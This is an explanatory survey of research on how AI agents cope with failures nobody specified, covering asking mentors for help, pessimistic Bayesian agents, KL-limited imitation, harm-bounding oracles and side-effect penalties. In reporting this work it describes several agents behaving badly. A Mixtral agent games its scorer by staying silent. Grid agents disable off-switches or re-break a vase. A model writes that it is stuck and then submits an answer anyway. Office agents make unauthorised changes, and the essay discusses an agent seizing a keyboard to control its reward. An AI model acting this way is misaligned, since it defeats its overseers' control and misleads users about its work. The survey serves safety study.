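Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send requests less often. These changes should help in the next power cut. An alert for a sudden increase in requests of any kind would also cover events that nobody has listed.

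### When the mentor is wrong

When an agent asks a person for help, a prompt answer can also be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then asked a remote worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt, but the car would have done better to stay stopped.

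The theorems do not protect the agent from its mentor's mistakes, because they compare the agent only with the mentor. If the mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the robot on each crossing, the robot has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 crossings with the mentor in control, and an agent with zero regret does no better. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better not to use AI at all. Unknown unknowns make such a mentor harder to find, because a mentor who has also never met the hazard may confidently give the wrong answer.

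Even a good mentor may take over too late. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a theoretical agent that normally acts on its own but yields to a mentor when a specified catastrophic event first occurs. The mentor can then take precautions, up to shutting the agent down. The safety guarantee assumes that the mentors never cause such an event themselves. This may be hard to ensure, because a mentor inherits the situation that earlier actions created. If the agent has already built a successor, the mentor may be unable to stop that successor.

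On roads, the mentor may also be someone the agent has not asked for help. A police officer who waves traffic through a red light is giving the kind of guidance a car needs, provided the car recognises it. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California banned the company's taxis from freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to pass a rolling police roadblock. Shortly afterwards, in November 2026, Waymo recalled the taxis to update how they handle closed freeway lanes and intersections that people control by hand.

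### Can agents learn when to ask?

Experiments suggest that deciding when to ask for help is a separate skill. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and a robot arm. A "novice" agent that had mastered one set of tasks faced unfamiliar ones. At every step it could act or, for a penalty, hand control to an expert it had never worked with.

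To decide how readily the novice should ask the expert for help, the researchers simulated the situation using a deliberately weak agent, trained on only a few tasks, as the novice and the normal novice as its expert. Methods tuned in this way gave the best result in 14 of the 19 environments. No single method came first in more than three environments, and handing control to the expert at random, at a well-chosen rate, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

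In 10 of the environments, simple measures of the novice's confidence did significantly better than a detector of unfamiliar inputs. In many of these tests the new tasks were harder rather than strange to look at, so the result need not conflict with the warning that "uncertain is not unknown". It is still a reason for caution about the distance rule in the theorems, since unfamiliarity is not the same as needing help. All the methods fell well short of what was possible in the harder environments. Each attempt also ended with a reset, so the tests measured how efficiently the novice used help, not whether it avoided irreversible errors.

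Language models have had trouble noticing that they need to ask questions. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, made vague or contradicted three to five essential pieces of information in each. One task was to count "quick" pit stops, with no definition of "quick". Most of the gaps became apparent only after the model had started work. It could then ask a simulated colleague who had the answers.

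Four leading models of early 2026 solved 75 to 89 per cent of the tasks within three attempts when given all the information. When information was missing and they had to decide when to request it, they solved 4 to 24 per cent. The OpenAI models rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 detected it more often, but sometimes wrote that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. Newer models may do better.

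Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model by giving it 0.3 points for each useful question, subtracting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and adding a bonus for the share of gaps it found. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. This is encouraging for open worlds because it suggests that a model can learn to notice missing information in general. But in every task, a person had created the gap and knew how to fill it.

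An agent can also calculate whether to ask for help. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a weaker language model repeatedly estimates its chance of success from signs of its uncertainty, and hands the task to a stronger model when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty for calling it. Suppose success earns 10 points, the stronger model succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and calling it deducts 2 points. Handing over then earns 7 points on average, so the weaker model should do it whenever its own chance of success is below 70 per cent. If it estimates its chance at 80 per cent when the true figure is 40, it carries on and averages 4 points instead of 7. The paper proves that the method's regret depends on how accurate these estimates are, and in its simulations the method fails when they are poor. An unknown unknown is likely to make them poor, because the agent's estimate leaves out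 a way to fail.

### Doing without a mentor

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) studies an agent that has no mentor to ask for help but can decline to act. The agent starts with a policy that works well in familiar conditions but may behave unpredictably elsewhere. When an input looks too unfamiliar, the agent abstains instead of experimenting. Its performance depends partly on how often it meets inputs far from anything it knows.

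Such an agent still has to recognise unfamiliar inputs, and needs a safe way to do nothing. The hospital robot could usually wait safely against a wall, but not in a doorway.

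## Does assuming the worst protect against failures no one has specified?

The agents in the previous section need a measure of unfamiliarity to decide when to ask for help or stop. Designers can instead build caution into how an agent uses its beliefs. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that considers many models of the world and plans for the worst one it still finds plausible. They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a disaster, even if nobody has defined what counts as one.

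### Planning for the worst plausible model

The agent is an idealised Bayesian learner. Its world-models predict observations and rewards from the whole history so far, so it needs no list of states and no resets. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a plan is its expected discounted reward, rescaled to the same range. A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic the agent is. At each step:

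1. The agent updates its belief in each world-model by Bayes' rule and ranks the models from most to least probable.
2. It keeps the top models until their combined probability exceeds β, and ignores the rest.
3. It works out each plan's value under every model it has kept. The lowest of these is the plan's pessimistic value.
4. It picks the plan with the highest pessimistic value.
5. Before acting, it decides whether to defer to a mentor. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, with probabilities equal to its beliefs, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. If the result beats its own pessimistic value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if every plan has a pessimistic value of zero.

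Suppose the hospital robot has three models and can take the corridor or the ramp:

| | Model 1: the floor is dry | Model 2: the floor may be wet | Model 3: all rewards stop tonight | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | |
| Corridor | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.817 |
| Ramp | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.582 |

An agent that averages over its models takes the corridor. So does a pessimistic agent with a β of 0.85, because model 1 alone exceeds that share. With a β of 0.95, the agent also keeps model 2. The corridor's pessimistic value is then 0.1 and the ramp's is 0.6, so the agent prefers the ramp. With a β of 0.98, it keeps all three models. Both routes then have a worst case of zero, so the agent calls the porter.

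In a robust MDP, the designer decides how far the adversary can change the probabilities. Here the agent's beliefs determine the set of models to consider, and that set changes as evidence comes in.

### What the agent achieves

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's performance eventually at least matches its mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero. Both results hold with probability 1 if the true environment is among the agent's world-models, the mentor's policy is among its models of the mentor, and the real rewards always stay above some fixed positive level. Because the agent never receives a reward of zero, there is eventually at least one course of action for which it no longer considers zero plausible.

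The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 point and one worth half a point. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

These results don't limit how long the learning takes. Cohen and Hutter give no regret bound, because traps like Hell make one impossible in general environments. The results also compare the agent with the mentor from whatever state the agent has reached, so any guarantee that it avoids such traps has to come from a separate safety theorem.

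The theorem concerns events, such as "the robot has just driven into the lift shaft". An event can be anything that a program could recognise from the agent's history of actions, observations and rewards. The designer sets a limit on the time and memory such a program may use, and gives the agent a class of world-models to match. Then for any event E within the limit, the probability that the agent never takes the action that first makes E happen is at least

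1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the agent's initial belief in the true world-model and c depends on how complicated E is. The guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime, but the mentor may still cause E.

### Why it avoids failures nobody has described

The proof uses a twin of the true world-model that makes the same predictions until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. The twin belongs to the model class because checking for E adds little computation. The c in the formula is the agent's initial belief in the twin divided by its initial belief in the true model. Because the two models make the same predictions until E happens, no evidence before then can change this ratio.

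Bad luck can lower the agent's belief in the true model, but the probability that this belief ever drops to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 in 100. Belief in the twin therefore also tends to stay above some minimum. If it stays above 1 − β, the agent can't ignore the twin, because its total belief in the models it ignores is less than that. Any plan that immediately causes E then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or calls its mentor.

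Nobody has to list the events in advance, because the class contains a twin for every event within the limit, harmful or not. But β may have to be extremely high. If w is 1 in 100 and c is 1 in 1,000, then to guarantee a 95 per cent chance of never causing E first, 1 − β must be at most 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 2 million. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone at first, so that the agent starts with much more belief in the true model. If w rose to one half, 1 − β could be one in 40,000.

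### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof covers failures that nobody has specified, but it assumes that the true environment is in the agent's class of models. If it isn't, the proof doesn't rule out the agent's belief in every useful twin falling too low. Using the class of all computable worlds would make this assumption much easier to accept, but no computer could run the agent exactly.

The event must also be detectable from the agent's history. If a wet corridor looks exactly like a dry one to the robot's sensors, entering it doesn't count as a new event, and the theorem gives no protection before the first slip. It also gives none once there is a precedent, so if the porter has sent the robot across a wet floor once and it got through, the robot may try again.

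The theorem covers actions that cause E immediately. In a forum post, Cohen (michaelcohen, 2020) explains that "taking an action that will probably lead to E later" also counts as an event. But this event may take much more computation to recognise, and so fall outside the limit.

### Is the agent too cautious to be useful?

The model class has a twin for harmless events too, so a very pessimistic agent avoids good novelty as well as bad. If a fire blocks both of the robot's usual routes, its best option may be a door it has never used, but it will probably wait for the porter. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good.

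Their own agent is less extreme because it ignores sufficiently implausible models. As it gains experience, its remaining models' predictions about the results of its usual behaviour also converge, so it can act normally in familiar situations. They add that people often miss patterns that the evidence makes 99 per cent certain, and an agent with a β of 0.99 could still use those.

This reply is less convincing when β has to be 0.9999995. michaelcohen admits that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than a person, and that its usefulness is unclear. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah doubts that any method that ignores what people value can both rule out every catastrophe and be useful enough to replace other techniques. But the post suggests that avoiding some dangers takes much less pessimism. For example, an agent may be unsure whether its reward depends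 on satisfying its operators or on which keys someone presses on a keyboard. If it keeps both models, seizing the keyboard looks bad because it would not satisfy the operators.

### Pessimism through a wider range of rewards

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* describes a later design that avoids the search for a worst model. The agent averages over all computable environments in the usual Bayesian way, but it believes that rewards can go as low as −L, while the real ones stay between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. If it assigns probability p to getting −L for ever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1) × p. If L is 99 and p is 2 per cent, that limit is −1, the level at which a mentor takes over.

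Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them, and they do so less and less often. Unlike the 2020 agent, this one has a known rate of learning. Over T steps, the number of steps at which it does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3).

The safety theorem says that if L is large enough for a given event, the agent will never cause that event before a mentor does. The proof works for every possible history, so unlike the performance guarantee, it doesn't require the true environment to be among the agent's models. This partly answers the objection about worlds that no model describes, but the event must still be something a program can recognise from the history.

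The required L doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event. This can make the agent very dependent on its mentors, because the expected number of safety takeovers can be as high as

L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where γ is the discount factor and w is again the initial belief in the true environment. With a γ of 0.99 and a w of 1 in 1,000, the bound is about 68,000 takeovers for an L of 99, and about 690 million for an L of a million. The real number may be much lower, but the paper reports no experiments. It suggests that more adventurous mentors could make useful novelty available, if someone could verify that they are safe.

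### Why staying close to an imitation is not enough

Designers could also try to prevent strange behaviour by keeping the agent close to what people do. Developers of language models commonly use a version of this, in which they train a model to imitate human writing, then improve it by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitation. The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is high if the agent often does things that the imitation would rarely do.

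*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that limiting a robot's divergence from a learned imitation can fail because the imitation is uncertain. Suppose the porter always sends the robot by the ramp, but the imitation gives the stairs a probability of 1 in 1,000. The imitation predicts the porter very well, with a divergence of only 0.001. A robot that always takes the stairs has a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, from the imitation, so a limit of 10 would allow it even though its divergence from the real porter is infinite.

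New situations make the problem worse, because the imitation has less evidence about what people would do in them. The proof again uses twins, which here weaken the safeguard. Every model of how people behave has a twin that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that people will pursue reward as effectively as possible. Past data can't rule out the twin, so the imitation must give it some probability. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then act as the twin predicts, with a one-off penalty that depends mainly on the length of a description of the event and the goal.

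This penalty doesn't depend directly on the amount of training data. As data accumulates, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest one remaining grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

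They also tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model from 2023. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Its total divergence from ordinary Mixtral was limited to 10 or 20, depending on the run. With a limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and the scoring program rated an empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum score. The first few silences used much of the permitted divergence, but after them ordinary Mixtral was also likely to stay silent. With a limit of 10, the agent did this less consistently.

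A divergence of 10 roughly corresponds to behaviour that the imitation would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student. Another language model, GPT-3.5, chose ordinary Mixtral's conversations over the agent's 85 per cent of the time when the divergence limit was 10, and 89 per cent when it was 20. The experiment shows that an agent can switch an imitation to simple, unhelpful behaviour with only a small divergence. It doesn't show that a dangerous strategy would be equally simple for a very capable agent, which the theory also requires.

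Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic imitation, which keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one model gives the corridor 0.7 and the ramp 0.3, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the imitation gives them 0.4 and 0.3. It asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the true model is among those it keeps and gives the stairs zero probability, the imitation also gives them zero, and no agent within a finite limit can take them.

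The agent asks for help less often over time, but in 2024 nobody knew how to compute such an imitation efficiently. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend a simple group of neural networks where catastrophe is possible, because the group might leave out an important explanation. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far an agent surpasses people.

### Bounding the probability of harm

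Pessimism can also serve as a separate check on any agent's actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee of wise people with different theories that fit the data equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. The average of the members' estimates of the probability of harm may be lower than the correct estimate, but the highest can't be.

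Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the check ranks them by probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and under them the chance that a trip will break the robot is 0.1, 2 and 50 per cent respectively. The average, weighted by probability, is 1.7 per cent. With an α of 0.05, the check drops the third theory, because 0.03 is less than 0.05, and the highest remaining estimate is 2 per cent. With an α of 0.02, it keeps all three, and the highest estimate is 50 per cent. A designer who tolerates a 5 per cent risk would allow the trip in the first case and block it in the second.

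Bengio and colleagues proved that if α is less than δ times the initial belief in the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate never falls below the true probability of harm. This holds even if the agent's choices affect its data. The true theory must again be on the list. The designer doesn't have to write a rule defining harm, but the system needs data that contain information about it. If blocking a hospital bed isn't harm under any theory on the list, the check won't prevent it. The pessimistic agent's protection is more general because it treats any new event as a possible disaster.

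The check was tested on a simulated game with ten options. Higher rewards were better, but a reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the game. The agent had to infer which of 1,024 hidden patterns determined the rewards. With a very low α, the check blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With an α near 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the check did about as well as averaging the theories' estimates, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse. Because each pattern started with a probability of 1 in 1,024, a 95 per cent guarantee would need an α below 0.00005, well into the overcautious range.

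### Building a practical version

Bengio's group has since made this kind of check part of a larger proposal called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues for keeping probabilities over competing theories, because a system that commits to one explanation may be confidently wrong. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) add a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much compared with staying silent. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor whose coordinated underestimates of harm let dangerous answers through the guardrail.

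That result concerns hidden goals, not missing knowledge. The 2026 paper measures safety against what an ideal reasoner would believe given the data, and excludes harm from mistakes caused by too little data. A predictor with no evidence about wet floors could therefore meet this standard and still send the robot down the corridor. The paper also gives only a list of requirements for part of the system, without a finished algorithm.

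A method that designers could use with existing models is simpler. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025), several generative models each assign a probability to every possible output. The algorithm picks a model at random, draws an output from it, and accepts that output with a probability equal to

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all the probabilities)

The designer chooses s. With three models and an s of 2, the algorithm always accepts an output that all three are equally likely to produce and never accepts one that only a single model would produce. If it rejects a set number of outputs in a row, it gives no answer. The method limits the damage one unsafe model can do, but models that share a flaw may all be likely to produce the same dangerous output.

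Any practical version of the ideal agents will also contain errors. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) studies the effect of replacing the ideal predictor with a learned one. A small average error may be concentrated in unusual environments and in actions that were rare in the training data. If an environment has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and the agent takes some actions ten times as often as the training policy did, the bound on the error can be 10,000 times higher.

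For the kind of mentor takeover used in *Golden Handcuffs*, Suwandi calculates how much safety margin the threshold needs so that an approximate agent always hands over control when the ideal agent would. Even that may not prevent a disaster. In one counterexample, an approximate agent defers at the same times as the ideal one but fails to avoid some events that the ideal one avoids. Testers therefore also have to check what the agent does when it keeps control.

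## How can an agent avoid damaging things its goal does not mention?

Pessimism mainly helps an agent avoid disasters, but an agent can also do a lot of minor damage while carrying out its task well. The hospital robot's reward depends only on deliveries and time. So if pushing a linen trolley out of its way is ten seconds quicker than going round, the robot will push it every time, even if the trolley ends up in front of a fire exit.

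A side effect is a change that an agent causes in something its objective does not mention. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives some real examples. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house. Another in South Korea caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that emerged only after people in Asia began using the machines. Designers can add a penalty for each kind of damage they think of, but they will miss some indirect effects because of the ramification problem, the difficulty of listing everything an action indirectly changes.

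It also matters whether the agent's model includes the thing it damages. The robot's model includes the trolley's position because the robot has to steer round it. But the robot's wheels might squeak and wake patients at night, and neither its model nor its goal includes noise. Researchers designed most of the methods below for cases like the trolley, which is missing only from the goal.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

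Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that an agent should treat its reward function as evidence of what its designers want. The agent assumes that they chose a reward that works well in the environments they had in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp( β × true reward the agent would earn in those environments by following the stated reward )

A higher β means the agent assumes its designers make fewer mistakes. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

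To avoid damage, an agent needs caution as well as uncertainty about its reward. Suppose the designers tested the hospital robot on lino and carpet, and builders later cover part of a corridor with a plastic sheet. The robot loses 1 point for each metre of lino it crosses. The true value of crossing a metre of sheet might be −20, −1 or +18 points. The tests included no sheet, so the robot would have behaved equally well in them whichever value was true, and the stated reward gives no reason to prefer one. If the robot considers the three values equally likely, their average is −1, and it will treat the sheet like lino if it maximises average reward. If it plans for the worst of the three, it will make a long detour.

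Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on a simulated robot that had to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer's map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps also had 5 per cent lava, which the designer had not considered. An agent that took the stated reward literally could drive through the lava, while the agent using inverse reward design reliably avoided it in the simpler tests.

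In those tests the agent had an indicator for lava. In a harder version, it received only 50 noisy numbers for each square, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. Many ways of weighting the 50 numbers fitted these examples equally well, and some of them heavily penalised the pattern that lava produced, so the cautious agent still avoided lava even though it had no category for it. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The behaviour it had to learn from was then based on those labels, which do not depend linearly on the 50 numbers, so the true reward was harder to infer.

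This is encouraging for unknown unknowns, but the method has several limits:

- The agent avoids good surprises too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold.
- The true reward, or something close to it, must be among the candidates.
- The worst case depends on what counts as zero. If the designers measure every option against "go through the ward", that option scores zero under every candidate. The robot will then choose it unless some other option is better under all of them.
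- The agent trusts the stated reward in the designers' own tests. If they tested the robot around trolleys and forgot to penalise pushing them, the method will not correct the mistake.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) raise the last objection in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. Testing in more varied environments also helps. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines these rewards as separate pieces of evidence about the intended reward. This made the designers' work easier and improved the results.

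### Penalising lost options

Krakovna and colleagues instead penalise the agent for making situations harder to reach. At each step the agent receives its ordinary reward minus λ × d, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and

d = (1/N) · Σ max( reach(baseline, x) − reach(now, x), 0 ), with the sum over all N states x

Here reach(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. The baseline is the state the agent compares its current state with. The measure d is called relative reachability.

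In one small grid used to test relative reachability, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes it down into a corner, where it stays for good, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the right. If the first push makes 60 of 100 states unreachable and the second makes 10 unreachable, the penalties are 0.6λ and 0.1λ, where λ is the weight given to side effects, so the agent has a reason to take the longer route. An older measure, which considered only whether the agent could return to the baseline state, gave both pushes the maximum penalty, because the agent would end up on the wrong side of the box even if it pushed the box back. On a scale where 0 is the unsafe route and 1 is the best possible result, the agent scored 0 with the older measure and nearly 1 with relative reachability.

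Using the starting state as the baseline gives the agent a reason to prevent any permanent change, including changes that people want. In a simulated sushi restaurant, an agent with this baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.

The baseline could instead be the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This baseline can give the agent a reason to undo its own good work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline. With some versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

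Comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step avoids both problems. To include delayed effects, the agent predicts what would happen if it did nothing after either choice. But doing nothing can be harmful. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling it. The hospital robot could likewise stop in a doorway and stay there without any further penalty.

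Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with a set of extra goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action a in state s for changing how well the agent could achieve those goals:

penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing) |

new reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

Qᵢ is the most the agent could expect to earn on extra goal i after taking the action. Suppose the hospital robot has three extra goals, worth 8, 6 and 6 points if it waits. Pushing the trolley into a corner would change these values to 8, 5 and 1, a penalty of 6 out of 20, while going round would change them to 8, 6 and 5, a penalty of 1 out of 20. With a λ of 0.67, the robot loses 0.20 points by pushing and 0.03 by going round, so it goes round unless pushing saves more than about 0.17 points.

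The extra goals can be arbitrary. In tests by Turner and colleagues, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough. They argue that an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others, including whatever the designers really wanted. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome in five small grids.

| Agent | Leaves a crate movable | Avoids a person | Accepts being switched off | Saves a vase for good | Lets a pallet reach a person |
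|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, compared with never acting | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, compared with the starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, compared with never acting | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, penalising only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

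The full method penalises gains in ability as well as losses. It therefore penalises disabling the off-switch, because doing so would let the agent achieve more of almost every goal. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and penalised gains. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage useful changes.

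A strong penalty can also make inaction the best choice. In these grids, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, which reduced the value of every extra goal to zero. The agent's net reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, so it never finished when λ was above 1. Designers can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful, but the first useful behaviour is not necessarily safe. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent runs and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, though someone or something presumably still has to recognise those outcomes.

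Relative reachability is impractical outside small grids because it compares all pairs of states. Attainable utility needs only the values of the extra goals, so it should scale better.

### Asking what the agent may change

A person could often tell an agent in a few words whether a side effect is acceptable. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh describe an agent that asks which features of the world it may change, rather than asking a mentor which action to take. It sorts features into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about, and it leaves the uncertain ones alone until it gets an answer.

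In their example, a robot has to cross a building to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Two other routes involve moving a box and opening a door, and the slowest goes round the boxes but still uses the door. The robot first works out which questions have answers that could affect its plan. It needn't ask about a third box, for instance, because moving it would never be part of the best route.

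If the robot can ask about only a few features, it picks the question with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much better it could have done by asking a different question. Suppose the hospital robot has a safe route, but would save 10 minutes if it could cross a rug and 4 if it could move a chair. If it asks about the rug, the worst case is that the rug is forbidden and the chair is allowed, which gives a regret of 4 minutes. If it asks about the chair, the worst case is a regret of 10 minutes, so it should ask about the rug.

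Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm in 1,500 simulated 6 by 6 grids, each with ten carpets. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in much less time. Its advantage over simpler methods was largest when it could ask about four carpets and all ten mattered. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, they consider a robot that starts without a known safe route. It tries to ask about as few features as possible before it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

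The robot must have a complete model of its environment, because it can't ask whether it may make a noise if it has no variable for noise. It must also describe each feature in terms the user understands, such as a rug, because a user can't answer a question about an internal variable of a neural network.

### When the feature is missing from the model too

In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) tested agents whose models omit the feature that determines the damage. Their simulated robot pushes a box across a room as quickly as possible and doesn't know at first that pushing it over the rug dirties the rug. It learns a penalty from feedback, such as a person approving or correcting its actions, and then plans again. It still puts its task first, but may give up a limited amount of performance, called slack,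 to avoid damage. If the quickest trip takes 10 minutes and the quickest one that avoids the rug takes 11, the robot needs 1 minute of slack to avoid the rug.

Most kinds of feedback worked well when the robot's model included the type of floor. Corrections needed the fewest examples, while demonstrations did not always help, because they included no information about places the person never went. Without the floor type in its model, the robot had more trouble avoiding damage, because it could receive a penalty on one occasion and none on another for what looked like the same action. A robot like Innes and Lascarides' agent could treat this contradiction as a sign of a missing variable and ask an expert what differed.

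The second method in the same paper doesn't require the robot to learn anything about the damage. In environment shaping, a person looks at examples of the robot's routes and changes the surroundings. Each possible change has a value:

value = reduction in damage − cost of the change

If moving the rug has a penalty of 3 points and reduces the damage from 10 points to 2, the move is worth 5 points. The robot then plans a new route, and the person reverses the change if the robot can no longer do its task well enough. Changing the room can prevent damage that the robot could not otherwise have avoided. In the hospital, a nurse could lay a rubber mat outside the ward to reduce the squeaking. But somebody has to notice the noise, and the method is unsuitable if the robot's behaviour changes often.

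| Method | The trolley, which the model includes | The noise, which the model omits |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | Can help if the designers' tests had no trolleys | Can help only if the robot's raw sensor readings register noise |
| Relative reachability and attainable utility | Penalise pushing it into a corner | Give no penalty for it |
| Asking what may change | The robot can ask about it | The robot cannot ask about it |
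| Learning from feedback | The robot can learn a penalty | The feedback may seem contradictory |
| Environment shaping | A person can move the trolley | A person who notices the noise can reduce it |

A penalty on modelled changes may still indirectly protect things the model leaves out. A robot that leaves the trolley alone also won't spill a drink left on top of it, even if its model has no variable for drinks. But the squeaking changes nothing that the robot models, so the penalty won't prevent it.

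### Observing more than the task needs

Dietterich proposes that AI systems consider as many variables as possible, so that they can detect anomalies and unknown side effects. The project summary in Kumar's interview calls this a key principle. The hospital robot doesn't need a microphone to deliver medicine, but with one it could discover that the ward is much louder when it passes.

This seems to conflict with Dietterich's warning that more complex models need more data. One way to reconcile the two is for the robot to observe many variables but plan with only a few. Comparing the average noise level with and without the robot takes far less data than learning how noise interacts with everything else. The robot could then report the difference to a person.

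Observing many variables also produces many false alarms. If the robot monitors 100 independent variables, and each gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of trips, there will be at least one false alarm on 63 per cent of trips. The robot may also observe a change without knowing whether it is bad. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that a robot may see the scratch it has made on a wall without knowing that anyone minds. People may have to judge whether a change is bad, but they can cause problems too. AIhub's *Robust human organizations lessons for artificial intelligence research and application* (2019) recommends that AI systems monitor the people they work with as well as themselves and their environment.

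### Side effects in language-model agents

The experiments with robots and grids, from 2017 to 2022, used very simple worlds. Agents built on language models now work with real email accounts and calendars, and they also make changes nobody asked for.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised and counted any other change as a side effect. For example, if the user asked the agent to reply to a customer about a fault, commenting on the company's internal record of the fault counted as a side effect.

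The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that counted as successful. The second figure includes runs on 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, such as forwarding an email when two had the same subject, and these tasks counted as successful whatever the agent did. On the other 156 tasks, the agents made unauthorised changes in 4.1 per cent of successful runs. The agents had instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous, but they made a change without asking in 38.8 per cent of runs on the ambiguous tasks.

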